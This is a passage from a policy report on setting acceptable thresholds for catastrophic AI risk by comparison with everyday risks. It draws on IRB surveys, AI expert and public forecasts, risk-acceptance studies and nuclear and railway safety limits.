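The lack of a long record does not mean that the risk of a rare catastrophe is high. We know that dishwashers won't wipe out humanity because we understand how they work, even without three million years of observation. Engineers can also estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* applies a similar approach to scenarios in which attackers use AI.

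Small errors can multiply with this approach. Suppose an attack requires four independent steps, each with a 1 in 30 chance of success. The attack has about a 1.2 in a million chance of success. If the chance at each step is really 1 in 10, the attack has a 100 in a million chance, about eighty times as high. The steps also may not be independent, since an attacker skilled enough to make a virus is probably also better at spreading it.

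Where analysts have no data for a step, they have to rely on expert judgment, and forecasters disagree greatly about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Using American road deaths instead of British ones changes the baseline by a factor of about five, but the choice of forecaster can change the estimated risk from AI by much more.

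## Surveys of reviewers and forecasters

IRBs have compared research risks with everyday ones for decades, and AI specialists have more recently tried to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Surveys show wide disagreement within both groups about how large the risks are and how much risk is acceptable.

### How IRB chairs rated the same procedures

The most detailed evidence about IRBs comes from Shah and colleagues, who telephoned the chairs of American IRBs between May and August 2002. Of 224 eligible chairs, 188 (84%) took part. The interviewers described procedures that researchers might carry out on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research, and asked the chairs to classify each as minimal risk, a minor increase over minimal risk, or anything higher.

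The table shows some of the answers. The last column is the chance that two randomly chosen chairs would pick different categories, calculated from the survey's counts and excluding chairs who answered "don't know".

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Chance that two chairs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% | 30% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% | 57% |
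| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% | 63% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% | 64% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% | 52% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 5% | 23% | 65% | 44% |
| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% | 31% |

If the chairs had picked categories at random, any two would have disagreed 67% of the time. They disagreed only slightly less often about the allergy skin test. A single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority called minimal risk.

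Shah and colleagues treat a minor increase over minimal risk as something an IRB can approve, so they count 66% of the chairs as willing to allow the skin test. But when a study offers healthy children no benefit, the rules let an IRB approve only minimal risk. By that standard, only the 23% who chose the lowest category could have approved the test.

The drug study matters most for AI, because the interviewers stated the probability of death and said that the drug had no other adverse effects. The chairs still disagreed, even though they did not have to estimate the study's risk. Some may have had different ideas of how dangerous a child's everyday life is. The interviewers gave them no figures for everyday risk, and even Shah and colleagues appear to have overstated the danger of a car trip more than a hundredfold. Other chairs may have felt that no study with a known chance of killing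 a healthy child should be called minimal risk, however dangerous car travel is. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

The chairs rated the study of the drug found safe in 500 adults much like the other drug study, which is also odd. Even if none of the 500 died, the drug's risk of death could be as high as about 600 in 100,000, which is 600 times the risk in the other study. The chairs may have assumed that the true risk was far lower, since animal tests and experience with similar drugs also count as evidence. Still, the size of the risk seems to have had little influence on their answers.

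Shah and colleagues also asked about a lumbar puncture without sedation in sick children who had already had many of them. Six percent of the chairs rated the risk as minimal, compared with 2% for healthy children. That is a difference of only seven chairs, but the share who chose the highest risk category was also lower for the sick children, at 56% compared with 78%. Shah and colleagues suspect that some chairs used the daily lives of sick children as the baseline, as the relative reading of minimal risk would allow. But a chair who held the absolute reading could have given the same answer if she thought that children used to the procedure would be less frightened.

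Most of the chairs (62%) said that they relied on the daily-life definition "a great deal". These chairs were stricter than those who relied on it very little or not at all. For example, their odds of putting the blood draw in a higher risk category were 2.67 times as great. This may be surprising, because daily life includes football and car crashes, and a comparison with those risks could make chairs more permissive. Cautious people may also be more inclined to say that they follow the rules.

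### Committees reviewing real studies

A telephone survey of hypothetical cases cannot show how a committee would decide. The chairs had no research plan to read and no colleagues to consult, and a discussion might have changed their minds. They were also asked to classify the risk, whereas a committee may never do so. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (2016) reports that Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits.

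England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 research ethics committees, sometimes has many of them review the same application. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed the minutes from two of these exercises. Fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Six rejected it, and nine gave a provisional opinion, which usually means the researchers must make changes or answer questions. Twenty committees considered a study of boxes meant to make it safer for newborns to sleep beside their parents, and five rejected it. The committees often worried about different things. Only eight of the 130 themes in the minutes on the herbal trial came up in more than half the committees.

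These committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers. In a third case, twelve committees thought they were reviewing an ordinary application for a trial in premature babies and could raise concerns with the research team. Nine eventually approved it and three refused. All three objected to a plan to enroll babies unless their parents opted out, which they considered ethically invalid. This disagreement was about consent, so better data on the trial's dangers would not have settled it.

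More recent work has found similar variation. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* (2024) reports "fundamental disagreements" among IRB experts about research that only analyzes existing data. One participant thought some conservative institutions might class a study of a sensitive database as more than minimal risk, while others would class it as minimal. The classification can determine whether researchers need people's consent. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025) reports that review boards' comments in Japan vary substantially in detail and consistency.

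Some variation is to be expected in the American system, because regulators chose to leave the threshold to each IRB. Levine and colleagues point out that this reflects the National Commission's commitment to local control, but makes it harder for researchers to run a study at many hospitals. Local control would be much riskier for AI, because a national regulator that is too lenient about a dangerous model may put everybody at risk, whereas an IRB that is too lenient endangers only the participants at its own institution.

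### Attempts to reduce the variation

Reviewers could disagree because they don't know the rules. Stroustrup, Kornetsky and Joffe (2008), in *Knowledge of Regulations Governing Pediatric Research*, gave 41 members of five IRBs a five-question test on the American rules for research with children. The median score was one out of five, and a quarter of the members got nothing right. Members nevertheless rated their own preparedness at a median of 79 out of 100, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with their scores. Those who had attended lectures or had training specific to children knew more than the others. This is weak evidence that training works, because the study was small and did not test anyone before and after training. The study also does not show that members who know the rules agree more about risk.

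*Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 148 IRB chairs about trials that give a drug to patients for the first time. These trials resemble frontier AI in that reviewers must judge a risk with little or no human experience to go on. Although 91% of the chairs said that their IRB did an excellent or very good job of weighing risks and benefits, 38% did not consider it "very prepared" to analyze the risks. More than two-thirds wanted additional resources, such as a standard process.

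The variation that Trace and Kolstoe found was among committees in England that already used a standard template, which directs them to ten ethical topics. The template may still have helped, but the study had no committees without it for comparison.

Another possible remedy is a list of procedures ranked by risk. In *Ranking Research Methodology by Risk*, Kolstoe, Durning and colleagues (2023) asked 283 people, mostly ethics committee members and researchers, to rate the risk of 31 research methods from 1 to 10. Early drug trials and psychiatric intervention studies were rated riskiest, and the rankings were similar across professional roles and regions. Kolstoe and colleagues turned the results into a one-page guide for committees. But agreement about the order of risks does not settle where the limit should be. The American chairs broadly agreed that a lumbar puncture is riskier than a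 blood draw, but disagreed about which procedures counted as minimal risk.

Shah and colleagues hoped that data on everyday risks would help, and Rid and colleagues published a method in 2010 for reviewers to use such data. But none of these researchers tested whether IRBs given the figures, a list or training agreed more than IRBs without them, so the case for these remedies rests mostly on common sense.

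### Estimates of catastrophic AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

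The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

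If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic and cost-effective safeguards, the estimates for the top two risks fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%. The categories overlap, so adding the percentages would be a mistake.

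These estimates are hard to compare with everyday deaths, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. But suppose the 21.5% referred entirely to events that kill exactly one million people. The expected toll would then be 215,000 deaths over five years, or about 5 micromorts per year for each person in the world. An average American's risk on the road is 135 micromorts per year. A limit based on individual risk in everyday life could therefore allow a one-in-five chance, over five years, of an event that kills a million people.

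For human extinction, whether AI passes a limit based on American driving would depend on which forecast the regulator believed. Saeri and colleagues report that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023, produced an estimate of roughly 3% for extinction from AI this century. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 390 micromorts per person per year, nearly three times the American road risk. A forecast of 1% would give about 129 micromorts per year, just below the road risk.

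Both figures are well within the range of informed opinion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that individual estimates of extinction risk run from effectively zero to near certainty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave very high answers. The question had no deadline, so nobody can convert the 5% into an annual rate to compare with road deaths.

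Survey results also depend on who answers. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience much the same question beforehand, the median answer was about 50%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the same may be true of people who study it for a living. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be unusually concerned, especially because the experts rated only the risks in their own fields.

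### Whether discussion and expertise help

After three rounds that included discussion, Saeri and colleagues found that the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The published averages can hide this disagreement. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities is only 16.9% to 26.4%, but it describes uncertainty about the group's average, and individual experts may be much further apart.

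*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar procedure for estimating the parts of an attack scenario. Each expert makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion focused on the largest disagreements, after which the experts may revise their estimates but do not have to agree. This seems wise, since experts who feel pressure to agree may do so without having learned anything.

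One could try to find out whose estimates to trust. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that most forecasters lack, and they accept that this may make the probabilities less reliable. But forecasters with a good record on elections or wars may not be as accurate about AI.

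Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If AI solves one by then, that would count in favor of the experts who said 81%, but one result would be weak evidence of anyone's general accuracy. It would be even weaker evidence about their forecasts of catastrophe, since someone can be right about how capable AI will become and wrong about whether people will keep it under control.

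### Disagreements about size and disagreements about acceptability

People may disagree about whether to allow an AI system because they disagree about how large the risk is or about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one regulator thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and would accept up to 2%, given the benefits. Another puts the chance at 0.1% but would accept no more than 0.01%. The first regulator would approve the model and the second would refuse, even though the first thinks it is more dangerous. If new evidence persuaded both that the chance was 0.5%, neither would change their decision.

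Most arguments about AI seem to concern what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes 25% of disagreements about existential risk from AI to forecasts and 16% to evaluations. The largest group of root causes, at 40%, was differing views of what causes what. People who agreed about the forecasts could still disagree about what risk is acceptable. The IRB chairs had nothing to forecast about the drug with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and they still gave three different answers.

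Saeri and colleagues asked their experts how likely catastrophes were, but not what probability would be acceptable. They add that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The choice of framework hardly matters at that level, but it becomes important when estimates are closer to the limits people actually defend, as a developer's claim of a one-in-a-million risk would be.

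An everyday baseline could give the two regulators a common limit on acceptable risk, provided that they agreed on whose daily life to use and over what period. It would not help them work out how dangerous the model is.

### Whether such uncertain estimates can guide policy

One objection to using estimates of rare catastrophes in policy is that they are too unreliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the difficulty of checking them. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, and waiting for enough catastrophes to do so would defeat the model's purpose. Where data are scarce, making a model more detailed may only create a false sense of accuracy. Some researchers have used language models in place of scarce human experts,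 but this relies on AI systems to help estimate the risk from AI.

The usual reply is that any decision implies some estimate. Suppose a regulator allows a model that will save 1,000 lives a year, and its only danger is that it might kill all 8.3 billion people. If the regulator wants to minimize expected deaths, allowing the model makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 8 million per year. The decision implies a judgment about whether the chance is that low, even if the regulator declines to name a probability. A regulator who rejects this way of weighing lives would still need some view of whether the danger was large enough to matter. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models should help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty and do not have to predict the future perfectly.

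The reply shows that we need estimates, but not that they are good enough to compare with a numerical limit. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of the total damage from AI and still rank the same safeguards as most effective at reducing it. Such models may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but checking AI against an everyday limit requires a reliable estimate of the total.

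Jackson and colleagues add that enforcing a threshold may require cautious risk estimates, more likely to be too high than too low. Many current methods may underestimate risk, because analysts can study only a fraction of the ways AI might cause harm and leave out the rest. A system could then pass a limit based on everyday risks only because nobody had thought of the way it would fail.

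## Studies of the risks the public accepts

IRB members and AI forecasters are a tiny fraction of the people whom a frontier AI system could harm. Researchers can find out how much risk everyone else accepts by studying what people do or by asking them, and the two methods often give different results. This matters for an everyday baseline because the usual evidence that people accept the risks of ordinary life is that they go on living with them.

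### What people's behavior reveals

Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969) is the best-known attempt to infer acceptable risk from behavior. Starr, an American engineer, thought that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial and error. If so, accident records would show those balances, and a regulator could apply them to a new technology. For example, Starr estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year per million-kilowatt power station, and used this figure to judge nuclear plants.

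For each activity, Starr compared the number of deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars per person. For a voluntary activity such as skiing, the benefit was what people spent on it. For an involuntary one, such as living with an electricity supply, it was the contribution to people's income. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list three results:

- People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
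- The risk of death from disease seemed to be a "psychological yardstick" for how acceptable other risks were.
- Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so that an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

Starr based this standard partly on the history of the car. As driving became safer, more people drove, and by the time nearly everyone did, the risk had leveled off slightly below that of disease. He took that level as society's judgment of what risk was acceptable.

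The death rate from disease would be a very lenient limit for AI risk. Disease killed nearly 1% of Americans each year in the 1960s, most of them old. An AI system that imposed the same risk on everyone in the world would kill more than 70 million people a year. Even if the limit were divided by 1,000 because the risk is involuntary, it would allow more than 70,000 deaths a year.

The factor of 1,000 also depends on measuring risk by the hour. Suppose a sport carries a one-in-a-million risk of death per hour, and a factory exposes its neighbors to a one-in-a-billion risk per hour. By the hour, the sport is a thousand times as dangerous. But someone who plays it for nine hours a year and lives beside the factory all year faces a yearly risk of death of about nine in a million from each.

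Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his results. Starr's line for involuntary risks had only four data points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards had no benefit, so their place on the benefit scale was arbitrary. Without them, acceptable involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while for voluntary activities the best fit was a power of 1.8. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by 64 for involuntary activities and by about 3.5 for voluntary ones. The two fitted lines also crossed, so no single ratio separated voluntary from involuntary risks.

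Otway and Cohen also questioned how Starr measured the benefits. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another reasonable method gave at most $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap between the acceptable levels of voluntary and involuntary risk. The benefits of frontier AI are surely harder to value than those of electricity.

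Starr had attached caveats to these results, and Otway and Cohen mainly objected to readers who treated the results as laws of behavior. They thought that personal control and the ability to avoid a risk probably did affect whether people accepted it, but they had doubts about putting a number on the effect. Cars are also on the involuntary line, although most people would call driving voluntary. Someone who cannot get to work any other way has little choice about driving.

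Behavior reveals what people accept only if they know the risks and have alternatives. Otway and Cohen point out that accident records measure how dangerous activities were, not how dangerous people thought they were. People may also take a risk for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, Americans' incomes rose about fourfold while car travel rose about sevenfold, so more people may have bought cars because they could afford them.

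This problem is worse for frontier AI, because people cannot escape an AI-assisted pandemic by avoiding chatbots. The number of people who use AI is therefore almost no evidence of whether they accept its catastrophic risks.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues tried asking people instead. They collected judgments from 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, on the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and on how much risk would be acceptable for each.

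Participants generally thought current risks were too high. They also saw little relationship between an activity's risks and its benefits, although one would expect a relationship if society had already balanced the two. But when the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels participants considered acceptable, riskier activities tended to have greater benefits. Participants therefore agreed with Starr that greater risk is acceptable from a more useful technology, but not that society had already balanced risks and benefits correctly.

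Fischhoff and colleagues objected to Starr's method partly because it assumes that people had good information and real choices. A driver who wants a much safer car cannot reveal that preference if nobody sells one, and a miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other jobs. A regulator who took such behavior as acceptance would be treating people's lack of alternatives as a reason to impose more risk on them.

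The study also covered nine characteristics of each risk, including whether people took it voluntarily, whether they could control it, how new it was and how much they dreaded it. These reduced to two dimensions, which helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. In later studies with more hazards, Slovic and colleagues usually found that one dimension centered on dread, along with lack of control and potential for catastrophe. The other centered on how new and poorly understood the hazard was.

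Nuclear power scored high on both. The League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 activities, ahead of cars, while experts put cars first and nuclear power twentieth. An AI-assisted pandemic would presumably score high on both too, so people might reject that risk even if it were no more probable than the risks they tolerate on the road.

Slovic and colleagues later suggested that people might object to involuntary risks mostly because many of them are also uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic. If so, getting people's consent to a dangerous AI system would remove only part of their objection to it.

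Seventy-six members of one organization cannot represent a country, and they could ask for more safety in a questionnaire without having to pay for it. In *Risk within reason*, Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi warn that people are likely to be extravagant about reducing a risk when they do not share the cost. Starr's method is better in this respect, because people who drive or ski have given up money or time to do so.

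### Comparing an imposed risk with driving

A comparison with driving might help people understand the size of a new risk, even if driving does not show what risks they accept. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual that advised managers of chemical plants on how to talk to the plants' neighbors. It ranked types of comparison by how acceptable people were likely to find them. Comparisons of the same risk at two different times and comparisons with a safety standard ranked near the top. Comparisons with unrelated risks, such as driving or smoking, ranked at the bottom.

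Suppose a plant manager tells parents that the fumes are less dangerous than their drive to the meeting. The parents chose to drive and benefited from it, whereas the manager imposed the fumes on them. They may take the comparison to mean that they have no right to complain, even if the manager only wanted to explain how small the risk is.

But the ranking came from experience and judgment. When Emilie Roth, Granger Morgan and colleagues had people rate fourteen of the manual's comparisons for *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), the ratings did not correlate with the manual's predictions. This is good evidence against relying on the exact ranking, but weaker evidence that a comparison with driving is harmless, because people judging an imaginary plant have no reason to be angry with its manager.

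Whether the comparison informs or provokes people probably depends on how the speaker uses it. A doctor who says that a scan is about as risky as a long drive is helping a patient decide, whereas an AI company that says the same about its next model has already made the decision. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI safety. If the manual is right about which comparisons rank highest, the company would do better to compare the risk of a biological attack with the same risk before AI, or with a limit that somebody else has set.

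### Surveys about AI risk

Few surveys ask people what probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that comes close. It found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year. Noetel calculates from expert forecasts that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher.

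If the comparison is with aviation's 150 deaths a year, 4,000 times as many would be 600,000, or about 72 micromorts per person per year across the world's population. The forecast risk would therefore be 4,000 times a standard based on aviation, almost three times one based on the average Briton's risk on the road, and roughly half one based on the average American's.

An aviation standard for AI also needs a unit for measuring risk, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The 94% figure does not show that respondents had a particular unit or number in mind. Many may have meant only that AI should be very safe, and aviation is a familiar example of that.

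Other questions in the survey did give probabilities. Half the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Assuming the other half would have accepted a 1% risk, the median acceptable risk for these benefits is about 1%. If the catastrophe killed everyone and the risk was spread over a century, that would mean about 830,000 expected deaths a year, more than 5,000 times as many as aviation causes.

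The promised benefits explain some of the gap between the two answers, but probably not all of it. A comparison with aviation brings plane crashes to mind, while 1% sounds small. A regulator would set a very different limit depending on which question they used.

The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. This is evidence that many people would give up some benefits of AI for safety. It does not show that they would accept a 0.5% risk, because they may have supported the delay as the better of two bad options. The survey similarly made people choose between worrying that the government would regulate AI too little or too much. While 74% chose too little, people who expected the government to get it right still had to choose one of the two answers.

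Most other surveys measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Voters who rank other issues higher do not necessarily accept the risk, since someone who cannot pay rent may reasonably put housing and wages first and still want the government to stop a dangerous model. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of 3,543 Australians thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. That question did not cover how large a risk they had in mind or would accept.

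Answers about likelihood also depend on the format of the question. In one American survey, an estimated 66% of the public called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When the same pollsters later asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median answer was 15%. Few people would call a 15% chance of extinction "not at all likely", so unless opinion changed enormously between the surveys, the answers in at least one format must have failed to reflect what many people believed.

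A single event can also change people's estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after the event. It consisted of a talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and a discussion that included counterarguments. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by six points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the effect, because people chose from broad ranges and 61% did not change their answer. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. If such people's views on acceptable risk are equally unsettled, a survey may record first reactions that an hour's discussion would change.

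Surveys that ask about acceptance often use rating scales. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked people to rate the severity and acceptability of the risks in a scenario where generative AI helps resolve legal conflicts. The average severity rating was 3.02 out of 5. Such ratings can show which features of a system make people more willing to accept it, but a regulator cannot convert a rating of 3 out of 5 into a probability of harm.

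Some people may not accept any level of risk in exchange for AI's benefits, because they think creating AI is wrong whatever it achieves. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, 49.5% disagreed, and the rest either agreed or took no side.

Specialists have not settled on a number either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

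### How safe a driverless car must be

Self-driving cars are easier to ask about because people know what a car crash is and can compare the new risk with the old one. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The researchers worked out how safe each kind of car had to be for the same share of people to accept it.

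Survey respondents tolerated self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The risk had to be about a hundred times lower than the current risk of traffic before half the respondents found it broadly acceptable. For the average American, whose road risk is 135 micromorts a year, the first standard allows about 27 to 34 micromorts a year and the second about 1.4. The second is close to the limit of one in a million per year that many regulators use for individual risk.

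These results count against using the everyday level of risk as a ceiling for AI. People wanted a driverless car to be several times safer than a human driver, even though its risk would replace the human driver's. It would be odd if they were more lenient about a pandemic risk that added to the risk of driving.

People may want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers because they distrust machines more than they distrust other people. Another possible explanation is that most drivers think they are better than average, so a self-driving car as safe as the average driver seems less safe than their own driving. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found evidence for both explanations in three studies with 4,566 participants, and the demands for safety were hard to change.

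If overconfidence explains the demands, meeting them could lead to avoidable deaths. A car twice as safe as a human driver would halve the deaths from the driving it replaced. If a government kept that car off the road until it was five times as safe, people would die in the meantime whom the car could have saved. Regulators can use crash records to check whether a car meets either standard, but not to decide which standard to set. Overconfidence in one's own driving cannot explain opposition to catastrophic AI risk, though, because people don't believe they are better than average at surviving human extinction.

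### From acceptance to acceptability

The philosophical defense of everyday risk based on social acceptance rests on an inference from the fact that people accept a risk to the judgment that others may impose it on them. People disagree about how far this inference is justified.

The main argument for linking acceptable risk to the risks the public accepts is that the people who bear a risk should have a say in it. They know what they value, and an expert who counts only deaths may miss things that matter to them. The features of a risk that alarm people are often morally relevant, such as whether they chose it, whether anyone could control it, and whether they benefit from it. Starr's trial-and-error argument is that a society that can see the harm a technology does, and change course, will tend to reach a tolerable balance of risk and benefit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have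 the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds for AI, and call for a discussion of what level of risk "we, as a society, are willing to accept". Regulators could include the public through consultations, as US nuclear regulators have done.

The argument against using accepted risks as a standard is that people can accept too much or too little risk. In *Risk within reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that society overreacts to improbable but vivid dangers, and to dangers from frontier technologies that are hard to estimate, while doing too little about cars and diet. A government that copied these reactions would spend money on small dangers when it could save more lives by spending it elsewhere. People may also accept a risk only because they are resigned to it, like someone who lives beside a polluted river and cannot afford to move. Trial and error also fails when a catastrophe leaves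 nobody to correct the mistake.

If a developer argues that its model is acceptable because people already accept similar risks, a survey in which most people reject such risks undermines that argument, even if the respondents are mistaken about the danger. The developer would then need another argument, such as that the benefits justify the risk. A survey in which most people accepted the risks would be weaker evidence for the developer's case, because even if nine in ten Australians accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe, they could not accept it on behalf of everyone else.

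## Everyday risk in the regulation of nuclear power, railways and driverless cars

Regulators have to decide whether a reactor may start up or a new train may carry passengers, even if the public has not agreed on an acceptable risk. Since the 1980s, regulators in several countries have used the risks of everyday life to help set limits for dangerous technologies. They have used these risks in different ways, and their limits differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

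### A thousandth of the risk of accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two numerical safety goals for people who live near a nuclear power plant. For an average person nearby, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from other accidents "to which members of the U.S. population are generally exposed". For people in the surrounding area, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer.

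The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 223,000 deaths from unintentional injuries in 2023, in a population of about 335 million, or about 665 deaths per million people. The first goal allows the plant to add about a thousandth of that risk, which is 0.67 micromorts a year, or a 1 in 1.5 million chance of death. If 10,000 people lived near a plant that only just met the goal, other accidents would kill six or seven of them in an average year, and the plant would kill one about every 150 years.

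The result depends on what counts as an accident. About 100,000 of the accidental deaths in 2023 were poisonings, mostly drug overdoses. When the NRC set the goal in the 1980s, the accident rate was about 1 in 2,000 per year, which gave a limit of 1 in 2 million. Recalculating the limit with the 2023 figures would let a plant expose its neighbors to about a third more risk. Without the poisonings, the limit would tighten to about 1 in 2.7 million. A limit defined as a fraction of everyday risk rises whenever everyday life gets more dangerous, even though fentanyl deaths are no reason to accept more risk from reactors.

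The NRC avoided one problem with everyday baselines by using the national accident rate rather than the rate among a plant's neighbors, so a plant gets no extra allowance for being in a dangerous district. But the accident rate gives no reason to set the fraction at 0.1% rather than 1%. The choice was open enough that the NRC's advisory committee, an industry association and a reactor company all made their own proposals, according to the NRC's history of the goals. The goals are not a binding regulation, although they influenced the guidelines the NRC uses when considering whether to require changes at existing plants.

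The people near a plant bear most of the risk, while customers across a whole region use the electricity. A very low limit makes this imbalance easier to defend. However, the two numerical goals cover only the average individual's risk of death. The Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed no one promptly, so the accident would have added nothing to the risk measured under the first goal. The NRC's separate goal for society as a whole compares nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, but it is not numerical.

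### How Britain reached 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million

British limits on risk began with a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992.

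HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". HSE wanted a limit on tolerable risk, above which no plant could operate, and a much lower limit on acceptable risk, below which nobody would need to spend more on safety.

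To find the upper limit, HSE started with dangerous jobs. It found that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000. It observed only afterwards that this was, "as it happens", the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

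The order matters because people often describe the British limit as if HSE had derived it from road deaths. British roads have become about four times safer since then, judging by Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues' figure of 1 in 40,000 for 2019. If the limit depended on road deaths, it should have become four times stricter, but the consultancy Risktec still lists 1 in 10,000 as the usual maximum for the public.

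HSE relied more on everyday risks to set the lower limit. It proposed 1 in a million per year because this would add very little to the ordinary risks of life. This was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which killed about 40 people a year. HSE argued that a risk of that size does not worry people or change how they behave, provided that the activity brings some benefit and the operator takes proper precautions.

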